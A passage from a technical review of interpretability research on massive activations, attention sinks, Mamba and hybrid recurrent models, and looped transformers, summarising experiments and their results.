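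Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute a different step, the one that creates the spike. Sun and colleagues' formula assumes that the Swish function in the feed-forward layer leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao and colleagues compared the function's inputs and outputs at the first token in six models and found this approximately true only in Llama 2 7B, where the two had a cosine similarity of 0.97. In Qwen2.5-1.5B it was 0.23. (Sun and colleagues had allowed that the details vary between models.)

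They trace the spike to a single entry of the layer's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, entry 894 was 8.8 at the first token of one random text, while all other entries were below 2 in magnitude. When they fed the layer random vectors, moving the largest value to entry 894 produced massive activations, but moving it to entry 0 or 1742 did not. Their formula keeps the neurons that the large entry switches on and drops those it switches off, so it doesn't need the assumption about Swish. As in Sun and colleagues' formula, the output grows with the square of the input. A single entry is a special case of a direction, so the two accounts are more similar than their terms make them seem.

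Overwriting that entry at the first token with a sufficiently negative number removed the spike and lowered the first token's share of attention in the next layer from 0.89 to 0.46. The 0.46 may overstate how much of the sink remains, because early positions have few tokens to attend to. Uniform attention would give the first token in a ten-token sequence an average share of 0.29.

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace the origin of massive activations to one "massive emergence layer", layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. In that layer, the normalisation's learned scaling factors amplify the first token before the feed-forward layer does. This is largely compatible with the other descriptions, although Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5 7B. The disagreement is over softmax, because Shi and colleagues argue that sinks result from the first token's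 vector collapsing into a constant and are not an artefact of softmax.

The collapse probably explains how many ordinary models form their sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports that massive activations appear two layers before the sink in GPT-2, one layer before in Pythia and in the same layer in Llama. But the collapse can't be the general cause, because sinks remained in Sun and colleagues' models with altered normalisation and in Qiu and colleagues' model with gated values, even though the massive activations had mostly disappeared. Gates on the attention output removed most of the sinks as well, as the softmax explanation predicts.

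### High-norm patches and registers

Vision transformers develop similar outliers in patches of plain background. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues found that these patches had unusually long vectors, which held less information about the patch's location and more about the whole image than the vectors of other patches did. The outliers appeared in attention maps as bright spots on empty sky or walls. The team added a few learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output. The outliers moved from the patches to the registers, and the maps became much cleaner.

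Adding trained registers required training the model again. Nick Jiang and colleagues avoided that in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025). They found a small set of neurons that produce the outliers and, while the model was running, moved these neurons' large activations from the patches to an extra, untrained token. The extra token then worked much like a trained register.

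Fesser and colleagues show that the sinks in these models serve two functions. Some have value vectors close to zero and switch a head off, as in language models. Others have a value vector $v$ of ordinary length and broadcast it to every token. A token $i$ that gives such a sink a weight of $a_i$ receives $a_iv$, so the sink's updates are all multiples of $v$. In DINOv2-G, sinks that switch heads off were concentrated in the early and middle layers, and broadcasting sinks in the deeper ones. The two kinds look the same in an attention map, where each appears as one token that all the others attend to.

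Interventions confirmed the difference between switch-off and broadcasting sinks. Setting a switch-off sink's value to zero hardly changed the final patch vectors, but blocking attention to the sink did change them, because softmax then moved the weight to tokens with content. Setting a broadcasting sink's value to zero had a large effect, while replacing it with the value of a sink from another image had a much smaller one. In the heads tested, broadcasting sinks therefore seem to supply mostly a fixed vector, even though the patches that serve as sinks can hold information about the image.

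A version of DINOv2-G with registers still had both kinds of sink, now mostly in the registers. Registers therefore move most sinks out of the patches without removing the underlying computation. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, a gate reduced switch-off sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcasting sinks from 0.09 to 3.80. They then added a separate pathway that averages information over the image and returns it to every token, with a penalty for sending shared updates through attention.

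| Model | Broadcasting sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Segmentation score on VOC12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.09 | 60.2 | 60.1 |
| Gate | 3.80 | 61.0 | 59.5 |
| Global pathway | 0.04 | 54.9 | 52.7 |
| Gate and global pathway | 0.53 | 60.6 | 61.0 |

The model with the fewest broadcasting sinks performed worst, so a low number of sinks is a poor measure of how good a model's representations are.

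### Spikes before the attention layers of hybrids

Hybrid models let researchers test whether softmax attention drives massive activations, because most of their layers use a recurrent state instead. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun et al., August 2026) reported that where the spikes occur depends on where the softmax layers are. In hybrids with five recurrent designs, where one layer in 12 used softmax attention, the sink token's activation peaked immediately before the softmax layer in at least 99.4% of cases. The same pattern appeared in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters, from the Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5, Nemotron-H and Zamba2 families.

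The position of the softmax layer determines where the spike appears. When the team trained small models with a single softmax layer near the beginning, middle or end, the spike moved with that layer. In one larger model, they tracked a single entry of a token's residual stream. Layer 11 wrote a large value there, the softmax attention in layer 12 used that token as a sink, and layer 12 then cancelled most of the value with an update of the opposite sign. Sun and colleagues found the same sequence in ordinary transformers, where it spans most of the network instead of two layers.

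With more softmax layers, the spikes begin to merge. Su and colleagues measured how much of a spike's height remained in the recurrent layers before the next spike. In 1.3-billion-parameter hybrids based on Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design, 18.4% remained with one softmax layer in 12, 26.6% with one in six and 77.8% with one in three. A model with only softmax layers has a continuous plateau. Statistics from one layer of a hybrid can therefore be misleading about the next, so an analyst who compares activations across depth has to know where the softmax layers are.

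Gates on the softmax layers made the spikes much smaller but did not remove the pattern. The pattern also appeared in Qwen3.5, which has such gates on its softmax layers.

Su and colleagues also tested whether hybrids depend on the spikes. In six Gated DeltaNet models, they set the four largest entries of the first token's vector to zero before every softmax layer. Average accuracy on ten tasks fell from 51.6% to 29.4%, with relative losses of 21.9% to 63.6% in individual models. Accuracy fell most on tasks that required finding information in a long text. Setting four random entries to zero instead made little difference in the two models where they tried it.

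As with pruned circuits, normalisation enlarges whatever is left after a deletion. In the four-dimensional example, setting the 1,000 in the first vector to zero would raise the normalised second entry from 0.002 to 0.82. Su and colleagues controlled for this by keeping the original divisor, and substantial losses remained. The models therefore use the spike itself, as well as its effect on the scale of the other entries.

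### Accidents of design or useful parts

Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations and sinks occur together because of incidental features of the architecture, since a different design can suppress either one without worsening predictions. The damage from deleting spikes in hybrids seems to contradict this, but as with removing attention heads, deletion tests what a trained model relies on, while retraining tests what the task requires.

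Shi and colleagues' results illustrate both. They set entries of the first token's vector to zero at the attention input, in every layer after the one where the spike emerges, starting with the entries that have the largest scaling factors. Zeroing a tenth of the entries slightly raised a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B's average score on five benchmarks, from 64.4 to 64.9. Zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9. They take this as evidence that weakening a sink is better than eliminating it. But when they fine-tuned the model with all the entries zeroed, it scored 62.2, so the model can largely adapt to losing them.

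Attention sinks serve a real function, even if the mechanism is accidental. Heads need a way to contribute nothing, and without a gate, softmax forces them to put their attention on some token that can absorb it. Massive activations seem to provide a constant that the architecture lacks. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), research from 2024 found that they don't form if the attention layers have explicit learned biases. Their exact size matters much less. In one of Sun and colleagues' models, training without weight decay, which normally keeps weights small, tripled the largest activation to 12,275, while the sink ratio fell and predictions became slightly worse.

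Deleting the sink before drawing an attention map can therefore mislead analysts. In the 100-token example without a match, the 99 tokens after the first share a total weight of 0.08. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest to sum to one makes a head that is almost switched off look fully active. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector, as Kobayashi and colleagues did for BERT, removes the sink from the map and keeps the other contributions at their true size.

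## State-space and hybrid models

A state-space layer, like an LSTM, carries earlier input forward in a state of fixed size, but each new state is a linear function of the old one. This linearity lets the model process a whole training text in parallel. The layer has no attention weights to plot, but its linearity also lets an analyst write each output as a weighted sum of the inputs, much as in attention.

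### Mamba's hidden attention

Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023, is the best-known design of this kind. Each channel of a layer (one entry of the vector it processes) has its own small state $h_t$. If $x_t$ is the channel's input at position $t$, the layer computes

$$h_t=\bar A_t\odot h_{t-1}+\bar B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_t\cdot h_t.$$

$\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $\bar B_t$ how the input enters it, and $C_t$ how the layer reads it. Earlier state-space models used the same three quantities at every position. Mamba computes them from the current token, mainly through a positive number $\Delta_t$ called the selection gate:

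$$\bar A_t=\exp(\Delta_tA),\qquad \bar B_t=\Delta_tB_t,$$

where $A$ is negative. With $A=-1$, a gate of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and adds little. A gate of 3 keeps only 5%, so the current token mostly replaces what was there.

In *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, Ali and colleagues substituted the update into itself repeatedly, starting from an empty state. This gives $y_t=\sum_{s\le t}\tilde a_{ts}x_s$ with

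$$\tilde a_{ts}=\sum_m C_t[m]\Big(\prod_{k=s+1}^{t}\bar A_k[m]\Big)\bar B_s[m],$$

where $m$ runs over the entries of the state. The numbers $\tilde a_{ts}$ form a table like that of an attention head. Suppose the state has one entry, the decay $\bar A_t$ is always 0.5, and $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ are always 1. For three tokens, the table is

| | Weight on token 1 | Weight on token 2 | Weight on token 3 |
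|---|---|---|---|
| First output | 1 | | |
| Second output | 0.5 | 1 | |
| Third output | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

The weights in the last row add up to 1.75, and changing $C_3$ to −1 would make all three negative. Softmax weights, by contrast, are always positive and add up to 1. A Mamba channel also contributes almost nothing when $C_t$ is close to zero, so it doesn't need a sink to absorb unused attention.

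A Mamba model has far more of these tables than a transformer. A small vision Mamba has 384 channels per layer, each with its own table, while a comparable vision transformer has three heads per layer. Each channel's table is also a sum over the entries of its state. To apply rollout, Ali and colleagues averaged the tables of all the channels in a layer. The weights can be negative, so a weight of 1 in one channel and −1 in another average to zero, even though both channels use the token.

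The table also covers only part of a Mamba layer. Before the state update, a short convolution mixes each token with the three before it, so the weight on position $s$ applies to a blend of up to four tokens. After the update, the layer multiplies the result by an output gate, which can reduce it to zero. Ali and colleagues' second method, which highlights evidence for a chosen class, takes gradients after this gate, so it includes the gate's effect.

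### Attribution through the gates

A hidden attention map, like an ordinary one, doesn't show how the weighted inputs affect the prediction. In *MambaLRP*, Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues (2024) used relevance propagation, which divides the output score among the inputs. They started with gradient times input and found three operations where the total relevance changes during the backward pass.

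In three parts of a Mamba model, gradient times input assigns relevance that does not sum to the output, and MambaLRP corrects each one. The first is the SiLU function, $x\,\sigma(x)$. An input of 2 gives an output of 1.76, but gradient times input assigns 2.18 to the input. Treating $\sigma(x)$ as a constant restores 1.76. The second is the output gate, which multiplies two factors that both depend on the input. If the factors are 3 and 2, their product is 6, but each factor receives 6, for a total of 12. MambaLRP holds half of the product constant, so each factor receives 3. AttnLRP uses the same equal split for attention weights and values. The third is the state update, where MambaLRP treats $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ as constants.

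With these changes, the shares added up to nearly the whole output score, whereas the total from plain gradient times input was far off. In tests on text classifiers with up to 2.8 billion parameters and on an image model, MambaLRP also gave more faithful explanations than gradient methods and both of Ali and colleagues' methods. However, like the earlier rule for LSTMs, it assigns no share of the score to a token that affects the output only through the selection gate.

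*DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assigns credit to gates by comparing the log-probability of a fixed response in two runs, one with the original prompt and one with the tokens under study replaced by an end-of-sequence token. It then divides the difference among those tokens. Where two factors change together, it multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average across the two runs. For example, if an attention weight rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and the value it multiplies rises from 0 to 5, the output rises from 0 to 4. The value's change receives 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 of that increase, and the weight's change receives 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

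The same rule works for Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent design in Qwen3.5. Its layers store values under keys in a memory matrix. At each token, a retention gate sets how much of the memory remains, and a write gate sets how far the layer corrects the value stored under the current key. On the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B, deleting tokens in DeltaTrace's order lowered the response's score faster than deleting them in the order given by FlashTrace, a recent rival, on 9 of 13 tasks. On the plain transformer Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace did better on 10 of the 13 tasks, but worse on all three that asked for several keys at once. DeltaTrace's scores also depend on the replacement token, because they are calculated from a difference relative to that reference.

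### Steering, lenses and probes

Many interpretability methods for transformers need only a residual stream, which Mamba also has. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) tests three of them on Mamba and RWKV, another modern recurrent design. Its fairest comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer trained on the same text.

They first tested steering, which adds a direction to the activations to change a model's behaviour. The direction is the difference between the average activations for two kinds of answer:

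$$v=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{behaviour}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{opposite behaviour}].$$

Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and it hardly affected some behaviours, such as flattering the user, in either model. These are the largest effects over all layers, so steering at a typical layer had less effect. The effects in RWKV were smaller than in Llama 2 but more consistent.

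Recurrent models can also be steered through their recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues computed the same kind of difference for this state, and adding it once, at the last token before the answer, was enough to make RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. A transformer has no single vector that summarises all earlier text, so steering usually adds the direction at every new token. Steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, probably because a change to the stream also enters the state.

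The tuned lens transferred unchanged. It predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every layer, and its predictions improved with depth. The early logit lens readings were much worse for Mamba than for RWKV because Mamba uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn final vectors into predictions, so an early vector decodes as the token the model has just read. This sharing of the matrix is unrelated to recurrence.

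Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer questions wrongly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". Probes trained on easy "Alice" questions still picked out the correct answers to hard "Bob" questions, scoring above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance. The transformer gave similar results.

### Facts and names in Mamba

Patching also works in Mamba, although the model's components play different roles than in a transformer. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, ran Mamba-2.8B on prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", then replaced the subject with another, such as Pelé, and ran it again. They copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much this restored the original answer, "basketball".

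Two sites mattered for factual recall in Mamba: the last token of the subject in the early and middle layers, and the last token of the prompt in the late layers. Transformers show the same pattern, with feed-forward layers accounting for the early site and attention for the late one. Mamba has no separate feed-forward layers, and Sharma and colleagues found no component whose strong effects were limited to the early site.

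They could still edit facts with ROME, a method that changes one weight matrix $W$ so that the vector $k$ for a subject produces a new output $v$:

$$(W+\Lambda)k\approx v,$$

where $\Lambda$ has rank one, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. In a transformer, ROME edits the output matrix of a feed-forward layer. In Mamba, editing the matrix that writes a block's output to the residual stream worked best, but edits to two other matrices also succeeded in many layers. So a successful edit is poor evidence that a fact is stored in the edited matrix.

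Attention knock-out transferred only partly to Mamba. In a transformer, setting one attention weight to zero stops information from passing directly from one token to another. In Mamba, the convolution and a nonlinear function blend neighbouring tokens before they enter the state, so a single connection is hard to cut. Sharma and colleagues instead replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average, which cut that token off from all later ones. This also changed the tokens in between, so the researchers could not tell which information reached the final token directly.

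In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) took an earlier analysis of how GPT-2 identifies indirect objects and repeated it on Mamba-370M, using prompts with three names. In one prompt, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren are friends, Lauren and Isaac give away a necklace, and the model should name Lucas as the recipient. Because Mamba has a residual stream, they could patch the connection between any two layers and use a gradient approximation to find a small circuit, as in transformers.

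To find where information moves between tokens, researchers blocked this movement in all 48 layers, then restored it one layer at a time until the model was right about 90% of the time. Every set of restored layers that reached this accuracy included layers 15 and 39. Replacing name representations in layer 39 with averages for another name changed the model's answer. The layer stored each name at the token after it, and patching showed that the layer's convolution caused this shift. A hidden attention map of this layer could therefore show a large weight on the token after "Lucas", which a reader would easily misinterpret.

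### Induction through convolution

A simpler task helps explain why a model would shift tokens forward. In *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) trained small models on associative recall. The model reads a list of keys and values followed by one of the keys again, and must give that key's value. For example, the answer to "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" is "3". In a transformer, an early layer stores each key at the position of its value, and an induction head in a later layer uses this to find the answer.

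Arora and colleagues tested for this by corrupting the key, which ruined the answer, and then restoring the original activations at one position between the first and second layers. In their largest models, with 256 dimensions, restoring the activations at the value's position returned the transformer's probability for the right answer to 100%, while Mamba's reached only 5.4%. Restoring them at the final, repeated key returned Mamba's probability to its normal 90.3%, so its first layer had already retrieved the answer.

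This looked like a different algorithm, and Arora and colleagues at first described it as direct retrieval. But patching inside the first layer showed that the convolution moves information about each key forward, in most of the models to the position of the next key, where its window covers both the earlier key and its value. The state-space part then handles only the lookup. Mamba therefore performs induction within a single layer, using the convolution to associate each key with its value. Mamba failed to learn the task without a convolution, or with one that covered only the current token, but succeeded when the convolution covered two tokens.

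This agrees with Olsson and colleagues' experiment on transformers, where mixing each attention key with the previous one let even one-layer models develop in-context learning. Mamba's convolution provides the same mixing. Marin 535B-A23B also convolves its attention keys, so an analyst may not find a separate previous-token head in such a model.

The result depends on the task as well as the architecture. Arora and colleagues also built a version of the task in which keys and values come from a tree-structured grammar and need not be adjacent. Mamba still used its convolution on this version. Without the convolution, it learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's, which it had not learned on the simpler task.

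### The state sink

In Mamba, the selection gate opens unusually wide at the first token and at line breaks. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, call this the state sink, after the attention sink. The two can't have the same cause, because Mamba's weights, unlike attention weights, do not have to sum to one. Jiang and Zhang used the state sink to test a common shortcut: finding the units that respond most strongly to something and calling them its circuit.

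The test compared Mamba-1, in which every channel has its own gate, with Mamba-2, which groups channels into heads and gives each head a single gate. In the Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, 254 heads, or 5% of the total, had gates that responded specifically to the first token. The 254 heads with the strongest activation included 13 of these, about as many as a random set of the same size would.

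Jiang and Zhang silenced each set and measured how much the prediction loss rose, compared with silencing random heads. They then removed the shared heads from both sets and repeated the test. The table gives the results in nats.

| Model and predictions tested | Gate specialists | Most active heads | Specialists without shared heads | Most active without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, just after the first token | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
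| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, just after the first token | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In every row, removing the second set does at least as much harm as removing the first, so the gate specialists aren't the only important heads. But the last row is the only one where removing each set still does harm when the heads they share are left in place. In the other rows, one set's effect comes from the 11 or 13 heads it shares with the other. The evidence for two separate mechanisms therefore comes mostly from line breaks in the larger model.

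In the specialist heads of the two Mamba-2 models, altering the gate signal used to identify those heads changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. This comparison understates the gate's effect, because even the strongest change to the gate removed only the part that depends on the token. A learned constant remained, so the heads could still write to their state at a fixed rate. In Mamba-1, the same intervention also removed the constant, and it raised the loss just after the first token by 1.7 to 3.0 nats.

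The specialist heads matter for more than the first few tokens. Silencing them in the larger Mamba-2 model reduced its success at finding a fact in a 1,024-token text from 30 out of 30 to none, while silencing other heads with similarly large gate activity left retrieval intact. In Mamba-1, the same control also destroyed retrieval, so the loss of retrieval there is weak evidence that the specialists in particular are needed for it.

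Gate values can strongly affect how well Mamba-2 retrieves information from its context. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) gave two Mamba-2 models a name and then a phonebook in which to find that person's number. Putting the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phonebooks. Copying the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the word into a run without it raised accuracy to nearly the level with the word, and the reverse swap lowered it just as much. Multiplying the gates at those digits by a large enough factor gave almost perfect accuracy.

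These interventions changed the gates of every head at the tokens that the model had to remember, whereas Jiang and Zhang changed a few heads and scored other predictions. Yarden and colleagues also used probes to find out why the gates fail without help. Without the added word, a token's vector clearly showed that the token belonged to the requested entry only after nearly ten layers, and the gates reflected this several layers later. By then, the number had already passed through some of the layers that should have stored it.

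### How hybrids look things up

Hybrid models keep a few softmax attention layers because recurrent layers are poor at exact retrieval. Earlier research had concluded that the softmax layers do the retrieving, but had not established what the many recurrent layers contribute. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) studies the recurrent layers' role in Qwen3.5, which has three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer, and in IBM's Granite 4.0, which has 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax layers. The paper calls both kinds of recurrent layer linear attention.

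Zeng and colleagues prompted models with a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel, mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. When they cut Qwen3.5-9B off after different layers, its accuracy stayed at chance until softmax layer 19, where it jumped to about two thirds of the full model's margin over chance. They call this layer the reader. They then tested each block of three linear-attention layers in two ways.

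Removing a block means setting its linear-attention output to zero at every position, which tests whether the model needs the block. Without the first block, accuracy fell to 1%. Without the block just before the reader, accuracy stayed at 100% because later softmax layers recovered the answer. The reader's attention to the right entry still fell from 0.83 to 0.06, and the model's preference for the right value over a wrong one halved, so the block mattered even though unchanged accuracy would normally suggest otherwise.

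Transplanting tests whether a block's output determines which entry the model retrieves. The analyst runs two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger", and copies the block's output at the final token from the first run into the second. When Zeng and colleagues did this with the block before the reader, the model gave the value for "banana" in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt format. Transplanting any other block had no effect. Transplanting individual layers of the block before the reader also had no effect, so a search one layer at a time would not have identified that block's role.

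They named this block Address and the first one Encode. In this task, Encode seems only to convert each token into a form that later layers can use. Replacing it with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately did not hurt retrieval, but it made general prediction much worse.

The Address block could change either the reader's query or the keys it searches. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed the reader's attention, taking either the query or the keys from a run without the block. Normally, the right entry received about 230 times as much attention as a typical wrong one. This ratio fell to about 120 with the replaced keys and to about 4 with the replaced query, so the block mainly contributes to the query. This is Q-composition, a term from work on attention heads, but with a recurrent layer in place of the earlier head.

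The information comes from the block's recurrent state. Copying only that state from one prompt to the other, just before the final token, redirected the answer in 99% of cases, while copying the block's input at the final token had no effect. Expanding the reader's attention score into pairs of features shows which query features matched, but an analyst has to follow the state back through earlier tokens to learn how those features got into the query.

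The prompts make this easier than ordinary text would. Each one begins the answer with words such as "The value of mango is", so the state has to carry the key for only a few tokens before the value. A question that depends on much earlier text might need a different mechanism.

### Swapping blocks between model families

Qwen and Granite use different recurrent updates, and their developers trained them independently. Zeng and colleagues replaced one model's Address block with the other's. They used fitted linear maps to translate between the two residual streams and left both models' weights unchanged. The table shows the receiving model's accuracy. In the fourth column, the inserted block keeps its feed-forward layers but not its linear attention.

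| Inserted block and receiving model | Block removed (%) | Linear map only (%) | No linear attention (%) | Complete block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B into Granite 4.0-1B | 1 | 24 | 28 | 92 |
| Granite 4.0-1B into Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30 | 28 | 28 | 95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B into Granite 4.0-7B | 0 | 14 | 18 | 94 |
| Granite 4.0-7B into Qwen3.5-9B | 35 | 30 | 21 | 46 |

The controls show that the translation wasn't flexible enough to solve the task by itself, so in the first three rows the inserted block's recurrent computation solves it. The last swap mostly failed. For this test, Zeng and colleagues cut Qwen3.5-9B off after its reader so that later layers could not compensate, but even without a swap the truncated model scored only 75%. Granite 4.0-7B splits the job across two Address blocks separated by a softmax layer, and the team inserted both blocks without that layer.

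Larger Qwen models also use several Address blocks. Transplanting any single block did not redirect the answer, but transplanting all of them together did so in 98% of cases in the 27-billion-parameter model and 75% in the 35-billion-parameter model. Removing them all left accuracy at 100% in the 27-billion model but reduced it to 34% in the 35-billion model, which uses a mixture of experts. An analyst who knew the circuit only from smaller models could therefore test a larger one by transplanting a single block, see no effect, and wrongly conclude that the mechanism was absent.

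### The argument over architecture-specific methods

Some researchers consider it risky to develop methods that work on only one architecture. If the most capable future systems aren't transformers, detailed knowledge of attention heads may be little help in understanding them. A method that works on any architecture may also be more likely to identify the algorithm a network has learned, rather than a quirk of how one architecture implements it.

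The first language model that researchers explain should be the hardest, because nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that produces fluent English, and nobody can fully explain how even GPT-2 does it. The second should be much easier, particularly if networks trained on the same text learn similar algorithms.

The swap between Qwen and Granite is the best evidence for that last condition, because a block from one family could work in place of a block from the other. However, both are hybrids, and the task was simple. The similar location of facts in Mamba and Pythia also supports the condition. Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason for this similarity that is unrelated to architecture: a model that processes text from left to right can't identify a subject until the subject's last token, so it retrieves facts about the subject there.

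Arora and colleagues' work shows how knowledge of one architecture can mislead researchers studying another. They knew what induction looks like in a transformer, tested for it in the corresponding part of the other model, and did not find it. Knowing the algorithm eventually helped them recognise it in the convolution, but only after they had looked inside this component, which transformers lack. Even a small design change can make what worked on one model less reliable on the next. Gate activity identified the important units better in Mamba-1 than in Mamba-2, which differs mainly in sharing each gate among many channels.

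These studies also mostly addressed questions about facts, names and recall that researchers had already answered for transformers, which makes similarities easier to find. Barez and colleagues list questions about recurrent models that have no such precedent and for which experience with attention heads is less helpful. These include whether the models' states store features in superposition and how to trace a cause through a long series of state updates.

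Another reply is that safety may not require interpretability methods for every architecture. If researchers can interpret one model at a given level of capability, developers could use that model, provided they are willing to give up the advantages of the others. Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA already release hybrids, which cost less to run on long texts than models with softmax attention in every layer. If the more interpretable model used softmax attention in every layer, it would have to be worth the extra expense.

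## Looped and diffusion language models

Hybrid models run each layer once per token and generate text from left to right, as ordinary transformers do. Looped models run the same layers many times before they predict a token. Diffusion models fill in many positions at once and revise them over several steps.

### One layer, many computations

A looped transformer usually has a few ordinary layers at the start (the prelude), a block of layers that it repeats, and a few ordinary layers at the end (the coda). Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, call each run of a layer a virtual layer. Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two prelude layers, four layers in the loop and two in the coda, so 16 loops give 68 virtual layers. Virtual layer 12 is the second layer of the block on its third pass, and the same weights also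 run at virtual layers 4, 8, 16 and so on. Ouro-1.4B has no prelude or coda and runs all 24 layers four times, so its layer 12 runs at virtual layers 12, 36, 60 and 84.

An analyst who patches an activation therefore has to specify the loop as well as the layer and the token. Editing the weights of layer 12 changes all four of its runs. A sparse autoencoder for that layer must be trained on activations from either one loop or a mixture of loops.

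A looped model can perform different operations on different loops, even though the loops share weights. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained small looped models to follow eight-step walks through a graph, with only the final node as the target. In one model, the readings after each loop advanced mainly one node at a time on some walks and two at a time on others. The team then froze a model and trained linear maps to alter its state before one extra loop. One map made that loop advance by a single node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the map. Another made it advance by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. The weights were the same each time, so the incoming state determined which operation the loop performed.

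Much of this control worked through attention. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B to work out who holds a letter after a series of transfers. On questions with eight transfers, the model answered 251 of 256 correctly with the trained map and none without it. Copying only the attention weights of 16 heads from the runs with the map into the runs without it gave 248 correct answers. A similar patch in the small graph models raised accuracy only from 39.2% to 61.6%. A head's QK circuit is the same in every loop, but it can select different tokens each time because the vectors it compares change.

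### States that settle into a cycle

Blayney and colleagues tested whether the states stop changing as the loop repeats. If the state at the end of the block settles, the state after every layer inside the block must settle too, though usually at a different vector. For example, if a block's first layer halves a number and its second adds 3, repeating the block from 0 brings the state closer and closer to 3 after the first layer and 6 after the second.

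| Loop | After the first layer | After the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 5.25 |
| 4 | 2.63 | 5.63 |
| Limit | 3 | 6 |

The state ends up alternating between 3 and 6, which Blayney and colleagues call a cyclic fixed point. Huginn, Parcae and a Llama model converted to use a loop all settled quickly into such cycles, while Ouro kept drifting. Attention patterns settle along with the states, because each layer computes them from its input with the same weights on every loop. By the team's classification, only about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens on school maths questions did not reach a fixed point, and a long system prompt raised the share to 0.14%.

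In the example, the halving makes the number settle. Without it, the number would grow by 3 in every loop. Blayney and colleagues trained small versions of Parcae with up to 16 loops, fixing the factor that corresponds to the halving. With a factor of 0.25, the states settled and predictions stayed consistent for many more loops than in training. With a factor of 1, the states kept growing and predictions got worse beyond 16 loops.

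Earlier research divided the layers of an ordinary transformer into stages that mix information between tokens, build a useful representation of the text and then refine the next-token prediction. Blayney and colleagues measured mixing by how evenly the heads spread their attention, and found that looped models repeat a similar sequence of stages in every loop. Ouro's sequence resembled that of ordinary Llama models, although its developers trained it with a loop from the start. The converted Llama kept its first and last stages in the prelude and coda and repeated only the middle ones. Huginn's stages did not resemble those of any known ordinary model, perhaps because it normalises the residual stream after every sublayer and so suppresses massive activations.

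Ouro has no coda, so it has to produce a prediction at the end of each loop and partly undo that step at the start of the next. Logit lens accuracy therefore falls and then rises again within its later loops.

Once a looped model has settled, an explanation of one loop covers all the later ones. But the state has almost stopped changing by then, so the early loops still need their own explanation. This approach fails for Ouro because its stages drift when it runs for more loops than in training.

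### The search for intermediate steps

If a looped model reasons step by step, its intermediate results should appear before its answer. For 2 × 3 + 1, a lens should show 6 and then 7. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this order in Huginn, which they told to answer without writing out its reasoning. They used the logit lens and a "coda lens", which passes the state through the model's coda before decoding it.

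The two lenses decoded the same states into digits at different layers. After the first layer of the block, the logit lens returned mostly digits, while the coda lens returned words such as "answer" and "clarification". After the fourth layer, the coda lens returned digits, while the logit lens returned words such as "friendships" and "impulse". Lu and colleagues therefore used the most readable layer for each lens to track the intermediate and final results for 67 questions that the model had answered correctly. Both results rose in the rankings during the early loops, with the final result ranked higher. Around the sixth loop, the order reversed in most examples, and the team did not explain why.

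Lu and colleagues found little evidence of step-by-step reasoning but did not rule it out. Huginn was also a poor test subject because it answered only 19% of these three-number questions correctly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, increasing the loops from 4 to 32 raised its accuracy from 3.1% to 4.9%, whereas writing out its reasoning raised it to 24.9% under strict scoring. Huginn may have few hidden steps to find, since it can barely solve the problems without writing.

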